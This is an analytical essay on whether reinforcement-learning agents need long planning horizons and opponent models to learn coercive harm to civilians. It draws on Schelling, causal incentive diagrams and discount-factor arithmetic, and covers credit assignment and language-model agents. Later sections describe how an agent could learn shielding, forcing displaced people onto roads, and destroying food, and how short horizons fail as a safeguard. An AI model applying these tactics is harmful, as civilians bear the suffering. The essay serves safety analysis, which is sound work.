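# Planning horizon and opponent modelling as conditions for learned coercive harm to civilians

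## What is the difference between harming civilians incidentally and coercing through them?

A learning agent is a computer program that adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring. In a real or simulated conflict, such an agent can harm civilians incidentally, or it can harm them to coerce an opponent. Suppose one agent shells a road because an enemy convoy is on it. Some of the shells land on a village beside the road, and the agent ignores this because nothing in its objective refers to the village. Suppose another agent, fighting over the same road, shells the village itself so that the enemy government will give up the road to make the shelling stop. The villagers may fare equally badly in both cases, but the first agent would still fire if the village were empty, while the second would have no reason to.

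One claim about learning agents is that they need a long planning horizon and a model of the adversary's psychology to coerce an adversary by harming civilians, so short-sighted tactical agents will mostly harm civilians incidentally. Testing this claim requires definitions that distinguish coercive from incidental harm even when the shells fall in the same place.

Incidental harm to civilians is a side effect of an action and contributes nothing to the agent's goal. Instrumental harm to civilians is a means to that goal. Coercive harm is instrumental harm that works by changing an adversary's decision through suffering that the agent inflicts or threatens. "Harm" means the same thing throughout. On the counterfactual account, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) discusses alongside a causal one, a decision harms a person if she would have been better off without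 it. Both agents harm the villagers in that sense, and they differ only in whether the harm serves their goal.

### Brute force, punishment and denial

Thomas Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, separates brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds something whatever the opponent wants, and it succeeds if the attacker is strong enough, so it works against weeds and floods as well as armies. The power to hurt needs a victim with something to lose. Causing pain gains the attacker nothing directly, so unless the motive is revenge or sport, it is useful only if somebody changes his behaviour to avoid it. Schelling argued that the coercer therefore has to know what the adversary treasures and what scares him. The adversary, in turn, has to understand which behaviour will bring the violence and which will end it,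 because he has no reason to comply if the pain will come either way.

Schelling gives an example from the Mexican War. In 1847, after American guns had shelled Vera Cruz for forty-eight hours, the foreign consuls asked General Scott for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused because he was counting on the pressure inside the city to help bring about its surrender. Even if the shelling had harmed civilians only incidentally until then, his refusal made their suffering a means of coercion.

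Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force more by purpose than by weapon. Hunting down the Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, and raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the losses might have looked much the same. Brute force is also different from incidental harm. People who exterminate a population for its land use the deaths as a means but don't need anyone to give in, so the harm is instrumental but not coercive. Casualty counts are a poor guide to these differences, partly because successful coercion may produce very few casualties. Schelling pointed out that violence made the Danes submit in the Second World War, even though Denmark came through almost unharmed by European standards.

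Coercion can also work without targeting civilians. The political scientist Robert Pape, in *Hammer and Anvil*, a 2022 restatement of his book *Bombing to Win*, contrasts punishment with denial. Punishment, which Pape thinks rarely works, means attacking or threatening civilians or the civilian economy in the hope that the pain will outweigh the government's interest in the dispute. Denial means reducing the enemy's chance of getting what he is fighting for, often by destroying his forces in the field, until he concludes that further losses are pointless. An article in the defence-policy outlet War on the Rocks lists two more of Pape's categories: risk, which is closely related to punishment, and decapitation, which means attacking leaders. Punishment and denial both aim to influence the enemy government's decision, but only punishment does so through civilian suffering. A villager who dies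 because a denial campaign struck a nearby tank column has suffered incidental harm, even though the campaign as a whole was coercive. So an agent could look far ahead, model its adversary closely and still do no coercive harm to civilians, because it had chosen denial.

### A test for means and side effects

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes the distinction between means and side effects precise for an agent with a known objective. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for the agent's decision, features of the world and the agent's utility (here, its reward), and an arrow wherever one node directly affects another. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a feature when controlling that feature is a means of gaining utility. Everitt and colleagues proved that a single-decision diagram admits such an incentive if and only if a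 directed path leads from the decision, through the feature, to utility.

The road agent's diagram has two branches:

- shell the road → convoy destroyed → reward
- shell the road → village harmed

The village agent's diagram has one chain:

- shell the village → village harmed → government gives up the road → reward

On the road agent's side of the diagram, no arrow leads out of "village harmed". The definition excludes such side effects, even if every optimal course of action produces them.

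The definition behind the graph is a comparison of two expected utilities. Write U for the agent's total utility, X for the harm to the village, and X_d for the harm that would have occurred had the agent made some other decision d. An instrumental control incentive on X exists if, for every optimal policy,

E[U with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U],

where everything else stays as the agent's actual decision made it. Some invented numbers may help. Say the government gives up the road with probability 0.6 if the village suffers and 0.1 if it does not, and the road is worth 10 to the agent. Let d be the decision to hold fire. Now keep the shells falling but set the harm to what it would have been under d, namely zero (perhaps everyone had left the night before). The village agent's expected reward drops from 6 to 1, so the incentive is there. The same substitution leaves the road agent's reward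 exactly where it was.

A path from harm to reward makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. If the government would give up the road with probability 0.1 whatever happened to the village, the diagram could keep the same arrows, but the incentive would disappear. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agent gains from more harm or from less. A designer who subtracts reward for every civilian casualty also creates a path from harm to reward, which gives the agent an incentive to control the harm by avoiding it. Coercive harm therefore requires a path that runs through the adversary's decision and along which more suffering means more reward.

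The graph also cannot rank incentives by strength, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. This matters when one action serves two purposes, such as an attack on a village that shelters troops and whose people's suffering also puts pressure on the government. Schelling found this ambiguity in the naval blockades of both world wars, which might deprive the enemy's forces of supplies or make the war unbearable for the population. People made both arguments at the time, and they didn't need to choose between them as long as they regarded either purpose as legitimate.

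### Double effect and intention

Moral philosophers draw nearly the same distinction in the doctrine of double effect. It holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end is sometimes permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. A standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, contrasts a terror bomber, who aims to kill civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who aims at military targets and foresees that civilians will die. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) gives a test that machines can apply, in which an effect is a side effect if the agent could still reach its goal without the entities involved in that effect. Without the villagers, the attacker could still burn the convoy but could not pressure the government, so harm to the villagers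 is a side effect only in the first case.

The village agent matches the terror bomber well. The road agent matches the tactical bomber less well, because plausible versions of the doctrine also require the agent to keep the harm proportionate and try to minimise it. An agent that gives the village no weight does neither, so harm can be incidental without being permissible. Lawyers commonly treat double effect as the moral basis of the rule on proportionate civilian casualties, but Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, doubts that intention and knowledge can be separated as cleanly as the doctrine assumes.

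Some harms are so closely tied to an agent's means that it is hard to say whether they are part of those means. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it applies to the village agent. Strictly, the agent only needs the government to believe that the villagers are suffering, and forged photographs might work as well. Someone could therefore describe the real suffering as a by-product of producing convincing reports. A causal diagram does not solve this problem, but drawing one requires the modeller to decide whether the reports depend on the suffering. If they do, the suffering is on the causal path from the agent's action to the government's belief.

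Intention depends on an agent's own reasons and beliefs about the world, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on what optimal behaviour would gain in the situation as modelled. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent if that action were also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended the payout but not the loss of the car, because he would not have lit the fire if the money had been coming anyway, but would still have lit it if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues proved that intention nevertheless obeys the same path criterion as an instrumental control incentive.

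Intent to coerce and an actual causal path from civilian harm to concessions can therefore each exist without the other. A commander who bombs a city in the mistaken belief that its people will force a surrender intends to coerce, though no such path exists. The opposite case is more relevant to learning agents. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers later put it directly in front of the agent, the agent still carried on to the end. By the behavioural test it had not intended to get the coin, even though the coin had earned it reward in training. Similarly, a learner whose shelling of villages had earned reward in training might go on shelling after the government had conceded. Civilian suffering would have shaped its behaviour by producing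 concessions, but the agent would fail the test for intending either the suffering or the concessions. The definitions of instrumental and coercive harm therefore depend on what the harm contributes and leave open whether the agent has anything like a plan.

Observers can test whether an agent harms civilians because the harm is useful by changing whether it is useful. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes one variant in which a permitted act helps with the task and another in which the act is equally permitted but useless. A difference in behaviour between the two suggests that usefulness is the cause. For the agent that shells the village, the equivalent would be to train or test it in a world where news of the village never reaches the government, and check whether the shelling stops.

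### Reward, value and three kinds of horizon

Much of the relevant theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving reward, a number that scores the results. An agent's policy is the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does. Training alters the policy so that it collects more reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay, so the agent tries to maximise

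r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a situation is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there onwards. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but only about 0.1 per cent when γ is 0.5. An agent is myopic if its choices reflect only immediate or near-immediate reward.

A model-free agent learns from experience which actions earn reward, without an explicit model that predicts what happens next. A model-based agent uses such a model to compare possible futures. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself, or against agents learning alongside it, so it also learns from its adversary's reactions.

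"Planning horizon", meaning how far ahead consequences affect an agent's choice, can refer to any of three settings. The discount factor, γ, sets how much a delayed reward counts. Search depth is the number of steps that a model-based agent simulates before it acts. Episode length is how long a run of training lasts before the environment resets, and a concession that would have come after the reset does not affect what the agent learns, whatever the value of γ. An agent's horizon can be short in one of these senses and long in another. For example, a model-free agent with γ at 0.99 simulates no steps before it acts, but its learned values can reflect rewards a hundred steps away, at a little over a third of their weight.

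An agent's planning horizon affects which outcomes it has an incentive to control. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that optimises each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. It includes a proof, based on the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues, that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from the current step to the end of the episode, while an agent trained by MONA has one only on the state and rewards of the current step. For the village agent, this removes the last arrow of the chain whenever the government takes longer than one step to give way, unless the overseer's approval takes later steps into account.

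### The claim as two conditions

The claim that coercive harm takes sophistication contains two conditions. Under the foresight condition, the concession must fall within the agent's planning horizon, since otherwise it cannot make the shelling worthwhile. Under the adversary-model condition, the agent must have an opponent model, an explicit representation of another agent's likely actions, beliefs, goals or learning. In the strong form of the claim, this model must cover what the adversary fears and values. Schelling's remark about knowing what an adversary treasures supports the adversary-model condition for a strategist who designs a threat from scratch. It applies less clearly to a learner that shells a village more or less at random, gains the road, and does it again.

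Coercion might require only one of the two conditions, depending on how quickly the opponent concedes. If a local commander gives way within the hour, even an agent with a very short planning horizon can collect the reward, though it may still need an opponent model to know whom to hurt. If the concession takes months, the agent may need foresight but not an opponent model, because a patient model-free learner could learn the connection between the harm and the concession from reward alone. Foresight and opponent models might also make coercion more likely without being necessary for it. Short-sighted agents would then coerce sometimes, and short-sightedness would be a much weaker safeguard than the claim suggests.

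## Why would a short-sighted learner miss the reward of coercion?

Shelling a village can lead a government to give up a road, but the concession may take weeks. An agent can miss out on the concession in two ways. It may discount the future so steeply that a later concession is not worth the shells, even if it could predict exactly what the government would do. Or it may value the concession highly but never learn in training that shelling the village brings it about. A short planning horizon directly causes the first problem. The second can also affect patient agents, and it depends heavily on how their designers train them.

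### When is a late concession worth the cost?

Suppose that shelling the village costs the agent c immediately and raises by p the probability of a concession worth B, which arrives k steps later. The cost covers ammunition and anything the guns could have earned elsewhere. A reward k steps away keeps γ^k of its weight, so shelling pays if

γ^k · p · B > c.

As an invented example, let c = 5, B = 100, p = 0.25 and k = 50. An agent that did not discount would value the expected concession at 25, five times the cost c. At γ = 0.9 the discounted value is only about 0.13, so the agent does not shell. At γ = 0.99 it is about 15, so the agent shells. The discounted value equals the cost when γ⁵⁰ = 0.2, so the threshold is γ ≈ 0.968.

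Discount factors this close to 1 are hard to compare, so researchers often convert them into an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. A reward that many steps away keeps about 1/e, or 37 per cent, of its weight (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018, *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*). The effective horizon is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and about 32 steps at the threshold. An agent with an effective horizon of 32 steps can still find it worthwhile to wait 50 steps, because the expected concession is large enough even after some discounting.

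*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon differently, as the number of steps that contain all but a fraction ε of the total discount weight. With a constant discount factor this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. Setting ε to c/(pB) gives, before rounding, the longest delay at which the agent still breaks even. When γ is close to 1, this is roughly

longest worthwhile delay ≈ ln(pB/c) × effective horizon.

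Doubling the delay therefore roughly doubles the horizon that the agent needs, whereas a bigger prize shortens it only logarithmically.

The timing of costs and benefits matters as well. If the agent pays 0.1 per step for fifty steps instead of 5 at the start, discounting shrinks most of the cost along with the concession, and shelling pays if

γ⁵⁰ · 25 > 0.1 · (1 − γ⁵⁰)/(1 − γ).

This lowers the threshold. The threshold rises if the concession is a road that earns 1 per step from then on, because a learner that discounts the future steeply also undervalues that later income.

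| Terms of the example | Threshold γ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 5 at the start, concession worth 100 | 0.968 | 32 steps |
| Cost of 5 at the start, concession worth 1,000 | 0.925 | 13 steps |
| Cost of 0.1 per step for fifty steps, concession worth 100 | 0.949 | 20 steps |
| Cost of 5 at the start, concession worth 1 per step indefinitely | 0.981 | 52 steps |

If the government responds to accumulated suffering, a campaign also becomes more attractive the longer it has gone on. At γ = 0.9, the agent would never begin a fifty-step campaign with a penalty of 0.1 per step. But if it had already shelled the village for twenty steps, the reward for continuing through the remaining thirty would slightly outweigh the penalties. A short-sighted agent might shell the village for those first twenty steps for an unrelated reason, such as convoys repeatedly using the road beside it.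 Incidental harm could then turn into coercive harm without any change in the agent's horizon.

A longer horizon does not always favour the delayed reward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork in which one branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50 in turn. The discounted value of that branch is 50γ − 50γ², so the agent chooses it at intermediate discount factors and takes the other branch when γ is very small or very large. Coercion has the same structure if it brings a concession first and retaliation later. If the original shelling example also includes a loss of 40 at step 200, the agent still holds fire at γ = 0.9 because it barely values the concession. At 0.99 it shells, and at 0.999 it holds fire again because the retaliation outweighs the concession.

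### Discounting in experiments

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a grid world called Gathering. Either agent could fire a beam at the other, and two hits removed the target from the game for a set time. Firing earned no reward itself and was useful only because it left the shooter alone with the apples for a while. More far-sighted agents, those with higher discount factors, learned to fire more readily. The researchers thought this was probably because the benefit of firing came late. When apples grew back very quickly, even the far-sighted agents did not learn to attack, since neither agent could collect all the apples anyway.

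The agents in Gathering had no opponent models and treated each other as part of the environment. Removing a rival to take its apples is brute force in Schelling's sense, because it works whatever the rival decides. The experiment therefore links a longer horizon to instrumental harm, but it does not test whether far-sighted learners would threaten anyone. Economists have similarly varied the discount factor in pricing algorithms that learn to punish competitors.

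The effect of the discount factor γ can also be abrupt. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared planning agents that placed extra value on information with agents that did not. With γ between 0.9 and 0.95, the extra value made no difference on tasks that required several observations, because discounting cut off the benefit of the later observations. With γ at 0.99, it raised the success rate by 7 percentage points on a diagnosis task and by 22 on a task of choosing between uncertain options. An agent faces a similar delay if it has to probe a government several times before it knows what will change the government's behaviour.

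### Carrying out a threat that has failed

Making a threat can take much less foresight than carrying it out. Suppose that threatening the village lowers the agent's reward by 1, and that the government answers after five steps and concedes with probability 0.25. The threat is worthwhile if 25γ⁵ > 1, so γ only has to exceed about 0.53, an effective horizon of roughly two steps. If the government refuses, the agent must decide whether to shell the village, which would lower its reward by 5. Suppose also that, once it has refused, the government will not change its mind about this road. Shelling can then benefit the agent only by making the government take its threats more seriously in later disputes.

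Write e for the cost of carrying out the threat, q for the resulting increase in the probability of a concession at each later encounter, and m for the number of steps between encounters. Carrying out the threat pays if

q · B · (γ^m + γ^2m + γ^3m + …) = q · B · γ^m / (1 − γ^m) > e.

With e = 5, q = 0.1, B = 100 and m = 50, γ has to exceed about 0.978, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 46 steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 would therefore make the threat but not carry it out, and a government that knew this could safely refuse. The calculation also assumes that the encounters never end. In a known last encounter, carrying out the threat earns nothing at any discount factor.

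Even a very short-sighted agent can make a credible threat to shell a village if the shelling also destroys enemy guns, because carrying out the threat may then bring an immediate net gain. Learning agents may also carry out threats that game theorists would call non-credible, because a perfectly rational player would not hurt himself by carrying them out. In *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one neural network made offers and another accepted or rejected them, with the discount rate at 0.95. At first the second network accepted almost anything. After about 1,600 rounds of training it learned to invoke a "conflict deal", which cut both networks' rewards to −1, and keeping some chance of this outcome forced the first network to make fairer offers.

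The refusals led to higher reward by changing the other network's offers over later rounds of training. The discount factor γ within a single negotiation does not control that process, so a low γ may not stop a trained agent from acting on its threats.

### Stumbling on the right sequence

An agent whose γ is high enough to value the concession still has to shell the village before it can learn that shelling works. Many learners usually take the action that currently looks best and explore by occasionally taking a random one. Suppose shelling the village is one of ten available actions and the government gives way only after ten consecutive steps of shelling. A learner that picks actions at random will shell the village ten times in a row with probability 10⁻¹⁰, or once in ten billion attempts.

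Researchers study this problem with a task called deep sea, which *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* uses to show why ordinary exploration fails. In this 2017 paper, the agent crosses an N-by-N grid and reaches a chest in the far corner only if it moves right at every step. Random choices succeed with probability (1/2)^N, so a grid of fifty rows would take about 10¹⁵ attempts. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses deep sea as a standard test, and the only agent it reports scoring well was one developed for efficient exploration.

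*Langevin DQN* (2020) points out that each move to the right also carries a small penalty, which makes success even less likely. Until the agent finds the treasure, it can learn only that moving right is penalised. Shells cost money, so each abandoned attempt at coercion likewise gives the learner another reason to stop before the government has had time to give way.

Even if a learner could choose how much to explore to maximise its reward, it might choose not to explore at all. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) calculated how many times larger a distant reward must be than a nearby one for exploration to be worthwhile. This ratio grows with distance and falls only slowly as the effective horizon lengthens.

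These odds depend heavily on what the government responds to. If it withdraws after any ten shellings in a fifty-step episode, consecutive or not, a learner choosing at random will succeed in about one episode in forty. A learner that keeps hitting the village while aiming at convoys will see the government withdraw without exploring.

### Tracing the concession back to the shelling

Once the concession arrives, the learner has to work out which of its earlier actions caused it, a problem known as credit assignment. One approach, Monte Carlo learning, adds up all the reward that follows an action and averages the totals over many episodes. When the delay is long, these totals are noisy because they include rewards from other events in the meantime.

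Suppose shelling adds 25 to the average total reward, as in the example above, but each of the fifty steps in between also brings an unrelated reward with a standard deviation of 20. Together, these unrelated rewards have a standard deviation of about 141. The learner would need roughly 270 episodes with the shelling and 270 without it before a difference of 25 was two standard errors above zero. Doubling the delay would roughly double the number of episodes needed.

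Hung and colleagues derived a formula for this effect in a learner that does not discount: when the intervening rewards vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio of the learner's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. They tested this with a task in which an agent had to find a coloured square in a maze, spend thirty seconds collecting apples, and then pick out the matching colour for a reward. When the apples were worth nothing, their agents with memory learned the task if γ was close enough to 1. When each apple was worth five points, none of the standard agents learned to look for the square. The final reward was the same in both versions, so an agent can value a late reward enough and still fail to learn how to get it.

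The other basic approach is bootstrapping, in which the learner updates its estimate of each situation's value from its estimate for the next one:

V(now) ← V(now) + α · [r + γ · V(next) − V(now)].

Here r is the immediate reward and α, the learning rate, sets how far each update moves the estimate. This update avoids waiting for noisy totals, but it passes credit back slowly. Suppose α is 0.1, there is no discounting, and every estimate starts at zero. The first time the agent earns a concession of 100, the situation just before it gains 10 and no earlier situation gains anything. The second time, the situation two steps before the concession gains 1, and the third time, the one three steps before gains 0.1. The first credit to reach a shelling fifty steps earlier is vanishingly small, and it takes many more episodes to build up. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER*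 that the number of updates needed to correct the errors in such estimates grows exponentially with the length of the delay.

Errors can also build up as they pass from one estimate to the next. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) found that this held back learning on long tasks, and that larger neural networks helped little or not at all. A designer cannot always fix the problem by raising γ. In *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a standard algorithm did best at γ ≈ 0.99, acted too short-sightedly below that and failed above it. An agent may therefore be short-sighted because its training algorithm cannot handle a longer horizon, even if nobody made it short-sighted as a precaution.

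Some of this short-sightedness is temporary. When an agent plans with a model learned from limited data, looking far ahead can compound the model's mistakes. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculated a bound on the resulting loss for small random problems whose true discount factor was 0.99. With fewer than 50,000 samples, the bound was lowest for a planner that ignored the future. Above 900,000 samples, it was lowest for one that used the true discount factor. *POMRL* (2022) likewise found that the best planning horizon lengthened with more data or better prior knowledge. A designer who keeps improving an agent's model may therefore have reason to lengthen its horizon.

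Agents that learn from recordings often train on short segments. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. If the shelling and the concession never appear in the same segment, the learner may have no evidence that one led to the other.

### Bringing the reward closer

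Several training methods make late rewards easier to learn from, and some let an agent coerce even though it acts only on immediate reward. RUDDER, a method proposed by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a neural network to predict an episode's total reward as the episode unfolds. Whenever an action changes the prediction, the method gives the agent that change as immediate reward. If shelling the village raises the predicted total by 25, the agent receives about 25 immediately instead of waiting for the government to respond.

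Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that this redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged and that, if the redistribution is optimal, the agent can compare actions using only their immediate redistributed reward. Such an agent would look myopic to anyone who inspected only how it chose its actions, because its foresight would come from the network that predicts the total.

One of the tasks used to test RUDDER had much the same incentives as coercion, with small penalties now and a large, uncertain reward later. An agent could either walk to a time bomb and defuse it, or run away. Each step towards the bomb brought a small penalty and each step away a small reward, but reaching the bomb gave a 50% chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. RUDDER learned the task faster than every method it was compared with, at every length of delay. Its advantage was smaller on 52 Atari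 video games, where it learned faster than a standard algorithm on 32 and more slowly on 20. RUDDER can also reward actions that made no difference, and it still needs some episodes in which the late reward appears.

Hung and colleagues used memory instead. In one of their tasks, an agent had to pick up a key, collect apples for a while and then open a door to get a reward. At the door, the agent recalled whether it had the key, because this helped it predict what would happen next. Their algorithm, temporal value transport, treated strongly recalled moments as important and added some of the later value to the reward for those moments. The agent reliably learned to pick up the key and the comparison agents did not, although it too had to pick up the key by chance a few times early on. The agent still discounted ordinary rewards, so its discount factor alone would have understated how distant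 a reward it could learn to pursue.

Hierarchical actions shorten the problem by letting the agent choose whole courses of action. If "besiege the village" is one option among ten, an agent choosing at random will try it one time in ten instead of one in ten billion. The delay also shrinks if the agent makes a decision every ten steps and discounts per decision. A concession fifty steps away is then five decisions away, and at γ = 0.9 the example's expected concession is worth about 15 instead of 0.13. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) found that rewarding such longer actions inside a sequence model let it learn from rare rewards where standard fine-tuning failed.

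Designers can also add rewards for intermediate progress, a practice called reward shaping. If they reward an agent whenever enemy morale falls, it no longer has to wait for a concession to learn that bombing a village brings reward. Shaping does not always speed up learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that learning could still be exponentially slow with one common family of shaping methods, which keeps the original late reward in place.

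Human examples can remove the need for an agent to discover coercion by chance. RUDDER can learn from episodes played by human experts and identify the key actions, even in episodes that went badly overall. An agent trained on records of past sieges could be able to use the tactic from the start.

### How OpenAI Five learned over long horizons

OpenAI Five, which in 2019 became the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esports game, showed that a model-free learner can cope with long delays. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and it acted about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured its horizon in game time as

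H = T/(1 − γ),

where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993) and continued its training with longer ones. Its win rate against the original agent rose up to the longest horizons they tried, of six to twelve minutes, though with diminishing returns. By the rule of thumb above, a horizon of twelve minutes would make a concession worthwhile after a delay of about nineteen minutes if its expected value were five times its cost.

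The network learned this without processing long stretches of play at once. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) reports a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300, which gives a horizon of about fourteen minutes by the same formula. Training passed error signals back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play, and the system's value estimates carried credit for more distant events.

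To help OpenAI Five learn, its designers also added rewards for events such as characters dying or collecting resources, which Berner and colleagues considered important for training. The system trained for ten months, mostly against itself, in a game that OpenAI could run on many machines at once. The designers lengthened the horizon of an already skilled agent, and did not expect one starting from scratch to plan that far ahead. A developer with a good war simulator might be able to copy this approach, but an agent learning from real campaigns would have far fewer episodes.

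### Long tasks for language-model agents

Language models face the same credit problem when developers train them as agents that use tools and act over many turns. Zhang's survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), reports that these training runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns and often end in a single reward for success or failure. GRPO, a popular training method, gives every action in a run the same credit. In one failed household task described in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), GRPO penalised every action equally, including the productive ones.

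Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found that researchers mostly respond to this problem by creating more detailed, step-by-step signals. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines credit for whole episodes with credit for single steps, and had the highest average success rates among the methods it compared on simulated household and shopping tasks. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a critic to rate individual steps and reports gains of up to 4.1 percentage points across five benchmarks. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes, among other methods, one that asks a language model to judge afterwards which steps mattered. The model could base that judgement on its general knowledge of how governments react, rather than only on statistics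 from its own episodes.

These results concern tasks without an adversary, whereas an agent learning to coerce would have to credit its actions for a reward that depends on another party's decision. Only 4 of the 56 main methods in Zhang's survey are for several agents at once. Zhang also shows that a record of actions and outcomes may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent shells the village in half its episodes and gains the road in all of them, and whether it shells depends on some hidden fact about the government's mood. The same record would fit a world in which shelling helps on average and one in which it does damage. In a simulator, researchers can restore the same situation and try holding fire, but they cannot rerun a real government's decision. An agent trained on historical records could therefore credit shelling for a concession that would have come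 anyway, and harm civilians to get it.

### Adversaries that react quickly

Both the valuation problem and the learning problem largely disappear if the adversary reacts within a few steps. With a delay of two steps in the original example, the threshold falls to γ ≈ 0.45, an effective horizon of less than two steps. An agent with γ = 0.5 would value the expected concession at 6.25 and give up 5 in reward to get it. If a single shelling is enough, an agent choosing at random among ten actions will try it about once in ten choices, and hardly any unrelated reward will arrive before the concession to obscure the result. The agent ignores every concession that arrives after the current step only if γ = 0.

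The number of steps before an adversary gives in depends on how long each step lasts. If a commander pulls back after two days, that is two steps for an agent that decides once a day. OpenAI Five made a decision every 0.133 seconds, so at its pace even a withdrawal after one minute would come about 450 steps later. A designer who set a low discount factor as a safeguard would therefore need to know how quickly each adversary might give in, measured in the agent's steps.

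## Which deliberate harms to civilians need little foresight?

An agent with γ = 0 can learn to use civilians as a means if the benefit is immediate, though it will never shell a village for a concession that comes next month. Some instrumental harms work physically or almost immediately, such as placing guns among houses or burning the crops that feed an enemy force. The claim that short-sighted agents mostly harm civilians incidentally does not account for these harms.

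### Civilians as shields

Suppose an agent decides at each step whether to fire its gun from an open field or from beside a village. The enemy shoots back less often near the village to avoid killing the villagers. Say the gun is worth 10, and the chance of losing it in any step is 0.3 in the field and 0.1 beside the village. Standing beside the village saves 2 per step on average. The agent gets this saving in the same step as it makes the choice, so it will prefer the village even with γ = 0.

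Learning this is also easy. The agent only has to keep a running average of its reward r in each place:

V(place) ← V(place) + α · [r − V(place)].

This is the bootstrapping update without the term for the next situation. About thirty steps in each place, or sixty in total, would put the difference two standard errors above zero. The delayed concession in the earlier example took about 540 episodes of fifty steps, or 27,000 steps. The agent also doesn't have to stumble on a long sequence of actions, because roads run through villages and guns end up beside houses anyway.

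An agent that places its guns near villagers gains only if the enemy chooses to hold its fire. An enemy that did not care about the villagers would fire just as often, and the guns would be no safer. Shielding, which the laws of war forbid, therefore fits the definition of coercive harm, because the danger to the villagers earns the agent reward by changing the enemy's decision. It is unusual only in that the enemy's own shells would cause the threatened suffering. The agent can learn shielding without knowing why the enemy holds its fire, because it only has to learn that it loses fewer guns near civilians.

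The same learner would learn the same habit if the houses only hid the gun from view. The danger to the villagers would then be incidental, since an empty village would hide the gun just as well. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by emptying the village in a simulator and checking whether enemy fire increased.

An opponent model becomes useful when the enemy's reluctance varies. Armies have sometimes attacked shielded targets, and an agent with a model might predict which commanders will hold their fire instead of finding out by losing guns. It might also seek a slower benefit, the support an enemy may lose at home and abroad if it fires and kills villagers. That loss can build up over weeks and depends on how distant audiences react, so an agent with γ = 0 would never learn to seek it.

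### Blocking roads with displaced people

An agent that forces villagers onto a road can delay an enemy convoy within hours. Part of the delay is physical, since carts and crowds take up space and would slow even a ruthless driver. The rest works like shielding, because some commanders will stop rather than drive into people. The delay therefore depends only partly on the adversary's decision.

Because the delay is short, an agent needs little foresight to value this tactic. In the earlier shelling example, the agent loses 5 and expects to gain 25. If the gain arrives after three steps, the agent finds the action worthwhile once γ exceeds about 0.58, an effective horizon of between two and three steps. The agent may not need to experiment to discover the tactic, either. Fighting displaces people whatever the agent intends, so an agent that shells villages for some other reason may find that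 enemy convoys arrive late the same day. If its designers reward it for delaying convoys, it could begin to shell villages in order to delay them.

### Destroying food and labour

An enemy force that eats from local farms will weaken if the farms stop producing, because hungry soldiers fight worse. Its commander can reduce the attacker's gain, for instance by bringing food from elsewhere. But the attacker gains even if the commander concedes nothing, which makes this brute force in Schelling's sense.

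If an agent burns a village's grain to starve the fighters who share it, the farmers' loss of grain is a means to that end. Their later hunger, strictly speaking, is not, because the agent would gain as much if an aid convoy fed the farmers the next day and kept the food from the fighters. Killing or driving away the people who grow the enemy's food is a clearer case of harm as a means, because the agent needs those people gone.

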